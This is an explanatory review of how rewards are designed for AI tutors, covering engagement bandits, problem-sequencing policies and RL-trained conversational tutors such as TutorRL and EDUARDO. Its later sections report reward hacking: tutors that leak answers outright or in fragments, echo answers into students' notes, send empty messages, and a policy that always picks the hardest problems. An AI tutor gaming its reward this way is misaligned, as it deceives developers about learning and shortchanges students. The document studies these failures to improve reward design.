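In simulation, the learned policy scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 and 0.640 for two fixed sets of instructions. The advantage disappeared with real pupils. Over 656 conversations with 359 pupils in March and April 2026, the policy averaged 0.565, compared with 0.569 for the company's usual instructions.

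The policy kept learning during the live test. In simulation it had often favoured a style in which the pupil tries to teach the topic to the tutor, but with real pupils it moved towards "Coach", a step-by-step style that opens every reply with a little praise or acknowledgment. Coach averaged 0.622 over 45 conversations, and the teach-the-tutor style averaged 0.558 over 164. The shift somewhat resembles the simulated tutor's tendency towards encouragement, but the praise may have had nothing to do with it, because the reward gave friendly exchanges almost no weight (0.008) and Coach also breaks the work into steps.

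Chang and colleagues also measured the share of conversations that led to practice exercises on the same day. It was 19.6% under the company's instructions and 20.8% under the policy, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). The policy used its top-ranked style in most conversations, and 19.1% of those led to same-day practice. In the rest, it sampled among the styles, and the share was 28.1%.

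None of this measured learning properly. Pupils got 71.4% of the exercises right under the usual instructions, 75.3% under the policy's top-ranked style and 64.3% when the policy sampled a style. The last group started exercises most often and did worst on them, but the differences in scores were not significant. The scores are also weak evidence about what pupils remembered, because pupils chose whether to do the exercises and did them on the same day as the chat.

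The treatment of messages is also confusing. The reward favoured conversations in which the pupil sent at least four substantive messages. Yet when the team found that the policy's longer conversations were about three turns shorter than the usual ones, they counted this as an improvement in efficiency. (Across all conversations, there was no significant difference in length.) It is reasonable to value both participation and brevity, since a pupil needs to take part but shouldn't have to chat for longer than necessary. However, a message count doesn't distinguish participation from dawdling.

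### Duolingo's reminders

The language app Duolingo has used a bandit on a far larger scale to choose the daily notifications that remind people to practise, a method Yancey and Settles described in a 2020 paper. Duolingo explained at the time that the program picks from a pool of pre-written messages and that its "payout" is a completed lesson. The data Duolingo released with the paper show whether each user "converted within 2 hours".

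The engineers first analysed about 200 million reminders and found two features of the data that made an ordinary bandit unsuitable. People with long streaks of daily practice tend to do a lesson whatever message they get, so messages written for them look more effective than they are. The engineers therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. People also respond better to a message they haven't seen before, so the program lowered the scores of messages the learner had seen recently, and spaced repeats using the forgetting curve the app applies to vocabulary.

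According to Duolingo, within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and tens of thousands of new learners came back to the app. In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, the blogger vicki lists the outcomes the researchers tracked, which include lessons completed and the share of users who returned after a given number of days, neither of which measures how much language anyone learned.

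Another weakness of the two-hour window is that it rewards a reminder when someone does a lesson at five o'clock that they would have done at nine anyway. The researchers counted total lessons in a live comparison, which guards against this because moving a lesson earlier doesn't add to the total. The bandit's reward was also fairly harmless compared with other engagement rewards, because the bandit could choose only the wording of a reminder and couldn't raise its reward by making the lessons easier.

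Duolingo says it used to judge changes to its app by the total number of sessions, on the theory that people who do more learn more. But a learner with 15 minutes can finish five easy sessions or three harder ones, so the metric favoured people "grinding on shorter, easier sessions". Duolingo then looked for a better measure of time spent learning. If it had trained a sequencing policy to raise total sessions, it would have rewarded the policy for steering everyone towards the easy ones.

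Return visits and time spent can also move in opposite directions. *Lessons From The Green Owl*, a former employee's memoir, describes a change to Duolingo's limits on app use. Users used to lose a heart for each mistake and, after losing five, had to practise, watch an advertisement or wait. Duolingo replaced hearts with an energy meter that runs down with use, partly so that it could set harder material without punishing errors. The number of active users rose, but total time spent learning fell. A policy rewarded for active users would have kept the change and one rewarded for time spent would have reversed it, but neither reward measures whether the change was good for learners.

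Engagement and difficulty don't always conflict. Duolingo reports that when it told learners what they gained from harder material, they studied more, came back more often and moved on to more advanced exercises. In a letter to shareholders, Duolingo (2026) also argued that better teaching can drive engagement and retention over time. If so, a company that rewarded learning could get much of the engagement as well, but a bandit that counts lessons within two hours would not detect this long-term effect.

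### Tutors that students don't open

Defenders of engagement rewards can point out that pupils learn nothing from a tutor they don't use, however well its reward tracks learning. Two sets of 2026 trials with real pupils strongly support this point. Neither tested a tutoring policy trained with reinforcement learning to hold attention, so the trials are evidence of how large the problem of low use is, but not of whether such training would solve it.

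*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils. Control pupils were supposed to work on it alone for at least two half-hour sessions a week, but 39% of them in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Averaged over all control pupils, use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week. The provider says benefits typically begin at around 30 minutes. The pupils who did use it tended to be higher achievers, and fewer of them received special education services.

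The other pupils had a human helper, who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading. Robinson and colleagues counted minutes as "usage" and stories read as "engagement", and the helpers raised both. Pupils with a helper read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, but from a low starting point. In the first district, control pupils read 0.28 stories a week, or about one a month. The helpers added roughly 22 minutes of use over the whole programme there and 98 minutes in the second district. Reading scores did not improve in either. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson cautioned that this doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because the pupils never came close to the necessary amount of practice.

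Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, got pupils much closer. Over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy's exercises during daily remedial mathematics sessions, with its conversational tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different practice software. The assigned pupils did about 30 extra minutes of Khan Academy practice a week and gained roughly 0.06 SD over a school year. Earlier research would predict a similar gain from the same exercises without an AI tutor.

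By the crudest measure Khanmigo was a success, since 96% of pupils sent it at least one message. Yet the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low classified the messages that pupils sent during exercises in the second year:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
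| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

A conversational tutor rewarded for each message could earn a high reward from these pupils while teaching them little, simply by breaking its questions into smaller ones to get more bare answers. Khanmigo withholds solutions and asks questions, so a bare answer may be an appropriate reply. But only about one message in seven contained clear signs of mathematical thinking.

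In January 2026 Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. Among pupils still in the remedial programme, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, but the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

Attention to a tutor can even draw students away from the course it is meant to support. Barshay also describes a University of Maryland trial in which 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their classes. The assistant lowered students' engagement and grades.

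The reply is right that use is necessary, but use is a poor objective to maximise. In Tennessee, scheduled sessions with a teacher in the room got students to practise without a policy trained to hold their attention. Scheduled time was not enough in the reading trials, and the comparison between them doesn't show why. In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues found both higher engagement and better results but did not show that one caused the other, so the trial doesn't establish that a policy should maximise engagement.

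A designer can train a policy to retain students without rewarding engagement itself. The reward would be the average learning gain of every student assigned to the tutor, including those who never log in or soon give up. Students who leave early would then usually lower the average, and hours of enjoyable, easy work would not raise it. This method requires testing the students who left. A school can do that because everyone sits the same exam, but an app mostly can't because its users can leave at any time.

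## Rewarding test gains when choosing the next problem

Test gains are closer to what schools want than speed or minutes of use. Nearly all the sequencing policies that researchers have tried on real students were meant to improve how much or how fast students learn. But designers calculate the gain in three quite different ways, only one of which requires students to take a test.

The obvious reward is a student's post-test score minus their pre-test score. Both scores come from the student's own work, but the reward arrives only once per student, after the policy has made all its choices. A second option is to give a point whenever a knowledge-tracing estimate passes a threshold, such as the 0.95 used in the Cognitive Tutors. A third is to reward the performance that a student model predicts. The last two provide feedback after every problem, but they depend on the model being right.

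A threshold can steer a policy away from learning even when the model is right. Suppose a student's estimate is 0.79 on one skill and 0.17 on another. With the four probabilities from the earlier knowledge-tracing example, one more correct answer would take the first skill past 0.95, and the student has about a 75% chance of giving it. The second skill would need three correct answers in a row, which has about a 15% chance. With only a few problems left, a policy that earns a point for each skill past the threshold will choose problems on the first skill. But in this model each problem has a 15% chance of teaching a skill the student hasn't learned. A problem on the first skill therefore produces 0.21 × 0.15 = 0.03 of a newly learned skill on average, about a quarter of the 0.83 × 0.15 = 0.12 produced by a problem on the second.

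Nothing leads it to return to a skill once the estimate has passed the threshold. If a student has just reached 0.95 on each of 20 skills, the model's estimates imply about a 36% chance that the student knows all 20, assuming the errors are independent, so at least one skill is probably still unlearned.

### A scheduler trained on real test scores

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, used actual test scores from real learners. They built a short linear algebra course for Amazon employees, with twelve activities covering three skills. Each skill had a video, a written explanation, a worked example and an assessment question. Learners took a six-question test, did the activities the program assigned and then answered the same six questions again. The total reward for a completed course works out as

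1 + (questions wrong before and right afterwards) − 0.2 × (activities assigned)

An activity is therefore worth assigning only if it produces at least one new correct answer for every five learners. The team chose 0.2 after trying many values on simulated learners.

The program had no records from earlier students. It learned while people took the course, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts a neural network in small steps. The average number of activities it assigned fell from about ten to about four, while the average test improvement stayed about the same.

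The learned policy chose activities for 1,830 of the 1,987 people who enrolled. Another 91 did all twelve activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own. People under the learned policy improved more than the fixed-order group and about as much as those who chose for themselves, and they did fewer activities than either group. The fixed-order group's smaller gain is odd, since they did every activity that the learned policy could have assigned. Fatigue, a poor order, or chance in a group that small might explain it.

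Bassen and colleagues found that more people finished the course under the learned policy than among those who chose for themselves, although the reward did not include dropout. The difference in dropout complicates the comparison of test gains, because the self-directed learners who stayed to the end may have been the more motivated ones.

In principle, the reward even favoured dropout. To encourage the program to explore, the team gave it a point immediately for each activity and took those points back only when it assigned the post-test. A learner who quit after five activities would have left the program with five points, whereas one who finished after five activities with two new correct answers would have left it with two. Training on abandoned courses without correcting for this could have taught the program to encourage dropout. Completion rates held steady, so there is no sign that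 this happened.

The reward also ignored questions that a learner got right on the pre-test and wrong later, so lucky guesses on the pre-test didn't count against the policy. But if an activity taught some learners to answer a question and confused an equal number who could already answer it, the reward would count only the first group.

### Forty-one studies and their baselines

By the end of 2018, researchers had run 41 controlled studies of reinforcement learning, or close relatives of it, with real learners. In 21, a learned policy beat every alternative on some measure, usually a test score or the time taken to reach mastery. In four more it helped only the weaker students, and in another four it beat some alternatives but not others. In one, the learned policy did worse than the alternative, and most of the rest found no significant difference.

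The results depended heavily on what the policy chose. In tasks like Atkinson's German vocabulary, where the items are largely independent, learned policies beat every alternative in 11 of 14 studies. When the content was fixed and the policy chose only the type of activity, as in Shen's logic tutor, they did so in four of ten studies and helped weaker students in another four. When the policy had to order topics that build on one another, it never beat every alternative.

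That last job is probably what most people imagine an adaptive tutor doing. If a pupil can't add fractions, the tutor has to decide whether to go back to the number line. Psychologists have fairly good models of how people forget isolated facts, but they know much less about how practice on one topic affects the next. A policy can learn those connections from records, but it needs a lot of them. Pupils in these studies were often also learning the same mathematics in class, which makes a policy's effect harder to see. Learned policies won outright in only three of the 15 classroom studies.

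Many of the wins were also over weak opponents. Of the studies that found a benefit, 71% compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to work well. Among the studies that found no benefit, the figure was 35%. Some researchers deliberately included a policy designed to teach badly, to check whether the order mattered at all. Beating a policy like that shows that order matters, but a school wants to know whether the program is better than the sequence in its textbook. (A random order isn't always a bad opponent. With vocabulary it spaces out the repetitions of each word, which helps people remember them.)

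Chung and colleagues make the same complaint about a list of trials that runs to 2025, and add that several combined the software with teacher training, making it impossible to tell which had helped. One baseline in their own simulations has a similar weakness. A rule based on knowledge tracing kept slow learners on the easiest level for all 15 problems, and their adaptive policy easily beat it. But the published formulas for that rule use an expected number of attempts instead of a probability, so the comparison is weak evidence about knowledge tracing. Their trial with real students used a stronger baseline, a fixed sequence from easy to hard like those in many courses.

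### How the Taipei tutor chose problems

Each module of the Taipei Python course had 40 problems, ten at each of four difficulty levels, and students usually had to do 15.

The policy's student model measures skill by the number of serious attempts a student would need on a standard problem, so a lower number means more skill. Three quantities describe a student in each module: how far the number can fall, where it ends up after long practice, and the learning speed s, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. After each problem, the gap between the current number and the final one shrinks by a factor of

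e^(−s × (1.2 + d))

where d is the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard.

The program can't observe these quantities, so it keeps a list of hypothetical students based on earlier records and gives each a probability. Suppose there are just two on the list, equally likely at first. Both start out needing five attempts and would eventually need one, but one learns at speed 0.5 and the other at 0.1. On a medium problem, the model expects about 4.2 attempts from the fast learner and 7.6 from the slow one. The real student takes four. The model gives that result a probability of 0.19 for the fast learner and 0.07 for the slow one, so the chance that this student is a fast learner rises from 50% to

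0.19 / (0.19 + 0.07) = 0.73

This method is called a particle filter, and each hypothetical student is a particle. A language model counts the student's attempts, leaving out submissions that only change the spacing or fix a typo. These counts explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

When planning, the program simulates each of the four levels 50 times over the next ten problems and picks the one with the highest average total reward. The paper's main text calls this total "performance", but the supplement shows that it measures how closely the program's choices match the level the designers consider right for the student's estimated skill, rather than predicting an exam score. The program earns 1 for a match and loses 0.25 for each level it is off. The designers consider the easy level right until the student has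 closed 40% of the gap, and the very hard level right once the student has closed 80%.

The designers set those cut-offs by hand, using their teaching expertise and data from the pilot. Chung and colleagues call the method model-based reinforcement learning, because the program learns about students from records and then plans with what it has learned. But the program never used exam results to revise what counted as a good sequence, so the trial largely tests the designers' theory that students learn most from problems just within their reach. One advantage is that the exam played no part in the reward, so the policy could not have learned to raise exam scores without teaching Python.

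### What the Taipei trial found

The course ran for about five months in 2025, and 1,047 students from ten high schools took it. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the adaptive sequence or the fixed one. Both groups had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, and everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. At the end they took a two-hour handwritten exam at school without digital devices.

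The main analysis covers 770 students. It leaves out 94 who dropped out or missed the exam, 29 whom the organisers flagged for cheating, and 154 seniors on a faster timetable.

| Students compared | Gain from adaptive sequence (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Main analysis plus seniors | 0.116 | between 0.05 and 0.10 |
| Python beginners | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| Some Python experience | 0.008 | 0.941 |
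| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | 0.752 |

Adjusting for students' backgrounds changed the main result only slightly, to 0.150 SD, with a plausible range from about 0.02 to 0.28. The difference was 3.6 points on the 100-point exam, on which students with the fixed sequence averaged about 32.

The main result is weaker with the seniors included, and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Technical delays meant that the adaptive program ran for only about half of the seniors' shortened course, which is a sensible reason to leave them out. But Chung and colleagues say this exclusion was not among those they had registered in advance.

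They also convert 0.15 SD into six to nine months of schooling by dividing it by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing countries typically gain in a year. That rate comes from ordinary schooling, and there is no particular reason to expect an optional Python course to follow it. Angel Chung, who led the work, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

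Beginners seem to have received nearly all the benefit. It makes sense that a fixed sequence would suit students who already know some Python, but the evidence that the two groups differed is weaker than the table suggests. A direct test of this gave p = 0.066. The same test for the two kinds of school gave p = 0.328, which is no real evidence of a difference. Every student had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen a college application, so these beginners were probably keener than most.

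### More engagement or harder homework?

Students in the two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive sequence spent about three minutes longer on each one. According to The Hechinger Report, they spent about an hour per module, while the other group spent half an hour or less. Over ten modules, that adds up to at least five extra hours. Chung and colleagues say the gain came without more instruction time, which is true of teaching time, but the students spent more of their own time on the problems.

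They used mediation analysis to test whether the extra work explains the better scores. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here time on the platform, and a part that doesn't. One equation estimates how much the adaptive sequence increased time, and another estimates how exam scores depend on both the sequence and time. The part passing through time was 0.185 SD, and the remainder was −0.030 SD. When they used the number of attempts instead of time, the two parts were 0.149 SD and 0.003 SD. Taken at face value, these results mean the whole benefit came from students working longer and trying more often.

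Only the sequence was randomly assigned, not the time students spent. A determined student may both work longer and do better on the exam for other reasons, but in the second equation the whole difference in scores would be counted as an effect of time. Chung and colleagues calculate that the estimated effect of the sequence through time would be zero if the unmeasured influences on time and on scores had a correlation of about 0.3. They don't claim that the analysis proves causation.

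The adaptive group had somewhat harder problems on average, and harder problems take longer and need more attempts. The measured engagement may therefore partly reflect harder homework. If so, a teacher could get some of the benefit without a particle filter by making the fixed sequence harder.

Chung and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation using their pilot, in which some students had received problems of random difficulty. Among 28 students, scores were 0.417 SD higher for each one-level increase in average difficulty, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.283). This does not rule out difficulty, because the estimate is nearly three times the effect of the whole trial and is too imprecise to support either view.

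Their better argument is that harder problems seemed to help students with Python experience more than beginners in the pilot, whereas the beginners gained in the main trial. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain that pattern, although half of the argument still rests on the same 28 students. Comparison with a third group, given a fixed sequence of equally hard problems, would have been much more convincing.

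### When the policy exploits the student model

A policy that trains on a student model tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. Chung and colleagues saw this in simulation when they trained a neural network with PPO on the same reward their planner used. The network learned to choose the hardest level every time.

The published equations show why this works. In the model, every student, even a beginner who has no idea how to start, learns more from a harder problem. For the slowest learner the model allows, four very hard problems close 81% of the gap, compared with 14 easy ones, and from then on very hard counts as the right level. Over a 15-problem module, always choosing very hard problems earns 12.75 out of 15 points for this learner and 14.25 for the fastest, excluding a separate penalty on the first problem. The network could therefore collect most of the reward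 without using any information about the student. Matching every problem to the student's level would earn all 15 points, but the program would have to work out how each student was doing.

Chung and colleagues fixed the network by extending the penalty for overly difficult starts to the first three problems. The planner in the real course didn't always choose the hardest level, but in simulation it also tended toward harder problems. On the scale from 0 to 3, it gave slow learners an average difficulty of 2.68, while a planner given their true learning speed would have chosen an average of 2.27. Simulated students solve every problem eventually, but a real beginner faced with a long run of very hard problems might stop coming.

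In a fractions tutor for American fourth and fifth graders, one policy set the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the pupil seemed to have mastered. Its developers first tested it on several student models based on earlier pupils' records, and most of the models predicted an improvement of at least one point on a 16-point test. But in a trial with 220 pupils, the new policy's group averaged 7.97, slightly below the comparison group's 8.12.

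One reason was that problems recorded as quick took pupils much longer when the policy moved them to the start of the sequence. The records were accurate, but earlier pupils had usually reached those problems after a good deal of practice. The simulations assumed that a problem would take the same time wherever it came in the sequence. Using several models was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't reveal this mistake because all of them shared it.

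### Students who game the tutor

Students can also distort the estimate of their knowledge. Ryan Baker, who studies how pupils use educational software, and his colleagues investigated "gaming the system," or getting through the work by exploiting the tutor's help and feedback. A student might click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or try every option until one is right.

The damage depends on how the tutor scores copied answers. If it counts them as correct, two are enough to raise the estimate past 0.95 in the earlier knowledge-tracing example, and the tutor then moves on from a skill the student may never have practised. If it counts any use of a hint as a mistake, copied answers lower the estimate, and a student who keeps copying keeps getting problems on the same skill, even if they already knew it and copied out of laziness.

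The first error is worse when the policy is rewarded for getting the student past the threshold, because the policy would learn to favour problems with generous hints, just as it could favour true-or-false questions. These problems would let the student finish sooner and increase the policy's reward, so neither the student's incentives nor the policy's would correct the error.

In 2006 Baker and his colleagues tried giving students extra exercises when a detector flagged them for gaming the tutor. The Taipei platform's designers guarded against gaming by instructing the chatbot to hold back answers and disabling copying and pasting, and the language model's filter stopped trivial resubmissions from counting as attempts. These measures wouldn't stop a student from getting a solution on a phone and typing it in. That student would need only one attempt, so the program would probably rate them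 as a fast learner and give them a harder problem.

After a video or written explanation, Bassen and colleagues' course asked learners whether they had fully understood it, and used the answer to choose the next activity. The course was even easier to fool in this respect, since anyone could click yes. But a yes added nothing to the policy's reward for learning, which came only from the test at the end.

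## Rewarding test gains in conversational tutors

The programs in Taipei and at Amazon could only choose what a learner did next. A conversational tutor writes every message of the lesson, so it can also hand over the answer, either by giving the solution or by leaving the student only trivial work. Much of the research on training these tutors is about how to reward a test gain without rewarding answer handover.

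### Why chatbots give answers

Language models used as tutors have a strong tendency to give answers. Macina and colleagues trace this to two stages of training. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text in which answers usually follow questions. Developers then train it on ratings of single replies, which favour immediate help. A tutor's question may help the student only several messages later, after the rater has scored it.

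*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sixth-grader stuck on a math problem. A tutor that expects a long conversation can find out what the student knows and suggest another attempt. If it expects no further messages, it may state the solution, since the student wouldn't answer a question.

Developers can instruct a chatbot to hold back answers, but they can't foresee every judgment a tutor has to make. They can also train it to imitate tutoring dialogues, but this can make it worse at mathematics. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small model this way, its score on a benchmark of hard problems fell from 75.4% to 66.0%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 73.6%. Human tutors are also imperfect examples to imitate. In the real transcripts behind TutorMoments, a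 tutoring benchmark, tutors used about 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem jointly with the student.

### Training on whole dialogues

Reinforcement learning over a whole dialogue can credit an early question for a later success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor, which later papers call TutorRL, using a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. The student model did not change during training. For each mathematics problem, the tutor and student held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. The student opened about half of them with an attempted solution, and the tutor opened the rest.

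Each conversation receives one reward at the end. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares this reward with the average for the eight conversations. If the average is 0.5, the tutor becomes more likely to produce all the messages it wrote in a conversation with a reward of 0.8, and less likely to produce those it wrote in a conversation with a reward of 0.3. Training therefore also reinforces poor messages in successful conversations, and it takes many conversations for these errors to average out.

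Simulated students make that number practical. EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues' tutor, trains on 256 conversations per round, so a typical run of 100 rounds uses 25,600 conversations and takes 10 to 12 hours.

### Retesting on the same problem

TutorRL's reward starts with the solve rate, the share of attempts that the student gets right when retested on the same problem with the dialogue still in view. A third language model judges the conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for helpfulness. If it rejects the conversation even once, the tutor loses a fixed penalty, λ:

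reward = solve rate − λ (if the judge rejects the conversation)

If a student solves a problem 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 50% of the time after good guidance, the tutor's expected reward without a penalty is 0.9 for telling and 0.5 for guiding. A penalty of λ = 0.5 lowers the reward for telling to 0.4, which makes guiding the better choice. But on a harder problem, where guidance works 10% of the time, telling would still be better, by 0.4 to 0.1. The penalty has to exceed the difference in success rates between telling and guiding, which varies from problem to problem.

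Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with six penalties and tested them with the simulated student on 500 new problems:

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

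With no penalty, training tripled the leak rate and produced the largest rise in the solve rate, a clear case of reward hacking. Tutors with low penalties also gave the answer away in fragments, even when instructed not to, by asking questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student only a sum to do.

The curve isn't smooth. A penalty of 1.25 did better on both measures than a penalty of 1, so some differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance in training.

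The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 still leaked the solution in 15% of conversations. In theory, any penalty above 1 should prevent this, because solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so a rejected conversation always gets a lower reward than an accepted one. Training may have been too short, or the training judge may have accepted conversations that the separate test judge counted as leaks.

A tutor can easily avoid leaks if it isn't rewarded for helping. When the team removed the solve rate from one version of the reward, the tutor leaked in only 3.4% of conversations, but it raised the solve rate by 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did.

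Leak rates also depend heavily on how they are measured. Macina and colleagues ran the same untrained model through their own test and found leaks in 93% of its conversations, rather than 29%, and in 83% of TutorRL's. Their test used a different judge and set-up, and its definition of a leak included naming the key method before the student had attempted anything. Leak rates are therefore useful for comparing tutors within one study, but not across studies.

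### A new problem and hidden tutor messages

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that a tutor could no longer raise the score by telling the student the answer. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite a large set of mathematics problems, giving each one different numbers or a different story but keeping the solution structure. EDUARDO teaches the original problem, and the student then takes a near-transfer test on the variant. In one of the 8,671 pairs, the original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The variant asks the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50, so a student who has only heard "53" gets it wrong.

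Before any teaching, the student attempts the variant 16 times. On the 34,034 problem, it succeeded three times (about 19%). EDUARDO then discusses the original problem with the student. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the official solution, so it has to do the mathematics itself.

Afterwards, the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's own messages. The student attempts the variant 16 more times with only these messages in view. The tutor's explanations can therefore help only if they led the student to write something useful.

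The gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If the student now solves the variant eight times out of 16, the gain is

(0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.38

If the score falls, the gain is the difference, so two correct attempts out of 16 would give −0.06. A length discount also reduces positive gains. The tutor can use up to 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per message before the discount applies. If every message ran to 225 tokens, the tutor would keep 80% of the gain, or 0.31 in this example. A separate allowance covers the tutor's private reasoning before each message.

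The conversation must also pass two gates. A judge model assesses each gate three times, and the majority result decides. The tutor passes the correctness gate if everything it says is right and it addresses every mistake the student makes. It fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing a hint as a question makes no difference, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as naming the method. If the conversation fails either gate, the reward is −0.2, whatever the test score.

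Because the penalty is fixed at −0.2, a tutor that has badly confused a student can get a higher reward by handing over the solution. A conversation that passes both gates but lowers the student's score by 0.3 gets −0.3. This is probably rare, since average gains were about 0.25.

TutorRL's penalty has to outweigh the benefit of telling students the answer. Telling should bring little or no benefit in EDUARDO's test, so the handover gate has much less to outweigh. The same settings worked for tutors of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

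During development, the tutor still found ways around the test. It told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the tutor's words into the student's notes. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". The tutor also sent empty messages and was rewarded for any progress the student made alone. Despite its name, the correctness gate also fails tutors that never engage with the problem or that dictate text for the student to repeat.

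Even with the gates, a student who has written down the steps can pass the test without understanding why they work, because the variant has the same structure as the original.

### The gates made the difference

To find out what each part of the design contributed, Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest tutor with one part missing at a time. They tested each version with the simulated student on 494 problems. They also used a scoring program to compare each version's messages with those of human teachers at the same point in recorded dialogues.

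| Version of the tutor | Gain on the new problem | Handover | Scored above the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| With the original problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the gain hardly changed, but the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often. Doing so no longer earned a reward, but it wasn't penalized either, so training didn't discourage it. The 13% is misleading because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student blank, and blank messages can't give away the solution. They were blank because the tutor had used up its allowance on private reasoning.

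Putting the original problem back in the test also increased handover, even with the gates in place, likely because the student could again use an answer it had copied into its notes.

These results suggest that the simulated gain is a poor measure of teaching. The student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. TutorRL and the untrained model it started from gave the solution in most conversations and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. The untrained version of the smallest tutor sent blank messages in 70% of its turns, and its student still gained 0.10. The student seems to benefit just from having several tries at a similar problem. A comparison with no tutor would show how much of the 0.25 is due to teaching.

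Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and at one size, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to random variation in training. The increase in handover from 31% to 61% is large enough to take more seriously, though a second run would help confirm it.

The gates didn't fully stop tutors from handing over solutions, either. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9% of conversations both before and after training, compared with 5% to 7% for two commercial Gemini models. Training clearly reduced the rate only for a 14-billion-parameter model, from 98% to 32%.

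### What the tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues also classified the largest tutor's moves before and after training, using simulated continuations of 100 moments from real tutoring sessions. The share of moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, and the share that explained fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The gates penalize both kinds of move when they give too much away. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests that the student justify something rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

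In one exercise, the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic: Katie's, which added 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubled each time. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to check, whereas EDUARDO asked the student what the key difference was.

Justification is not part of the reward, and Macina and colleagues describe the increase as something the tutor discovered. This is only partly convincing, because EDUARDO's training instructions included the claim that students remember best what they "put into their own words", which is a fairly strong hint. The comparison used plainer instructions, so the tutor had absorbed the habit, but the habit may not have come only from the reward.

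The tutor stopped assigning independent work. Each training episode covers a single problem, so letting the student work alone has no time to help before the test. Over a longer course, the failure to withdraw support gradually could matter a great deal. Affirming what the student had said stayed rare, at 2.0% of moves, because the reward gives no credit for it. The simulated tutor that earned engagement points for encouragement gave too much of it.

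Good instructions achieved much of the same result without any training. On TutorMoments, a judge model scored tutors from 0 to 1 for supporting the student, demanding rigour and avoiding too much help. With plain instructions, EDUARDO scored 0.96, 0.44 and 0.76, while the model it started from scored 0.60, 0.31 and 0.52. The starting model's scores rose to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.81 when its instructions spelled out the scoring criteria. This comparison favours instructions, because a tutor in a real classroom has no scoring criteria to follow. EDUARDO also used far less private reasoning per message, which makes its replies quicker.

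### Other ways to reward a dialogue

Other researchers have avoided a separate test. Nam and colleagues reward the tutor when the student solves the problem during the conversation. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) rewards each message according to the reply it will probably get. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade the teaching itself.

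| Tutor | What the reward counts | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL | Solve rate, minus a penalty | Solve the same problem with the dialogue in view |
| EDUARDO | Gain from pre-test to post-test, subject to two gates | Solve a new problem from its own notes |
| Nam and colleagues | Success within 20 turns, with more for an earlier success | Solve the problem during the dialogue |
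| Scarlatos and colleagues | Predicted chance of a correct next reply, plus a score for good practice | Nothing, because a model predicts the reply |
| PEARL | Eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support | Nothing, because a judge grades the dialogue |

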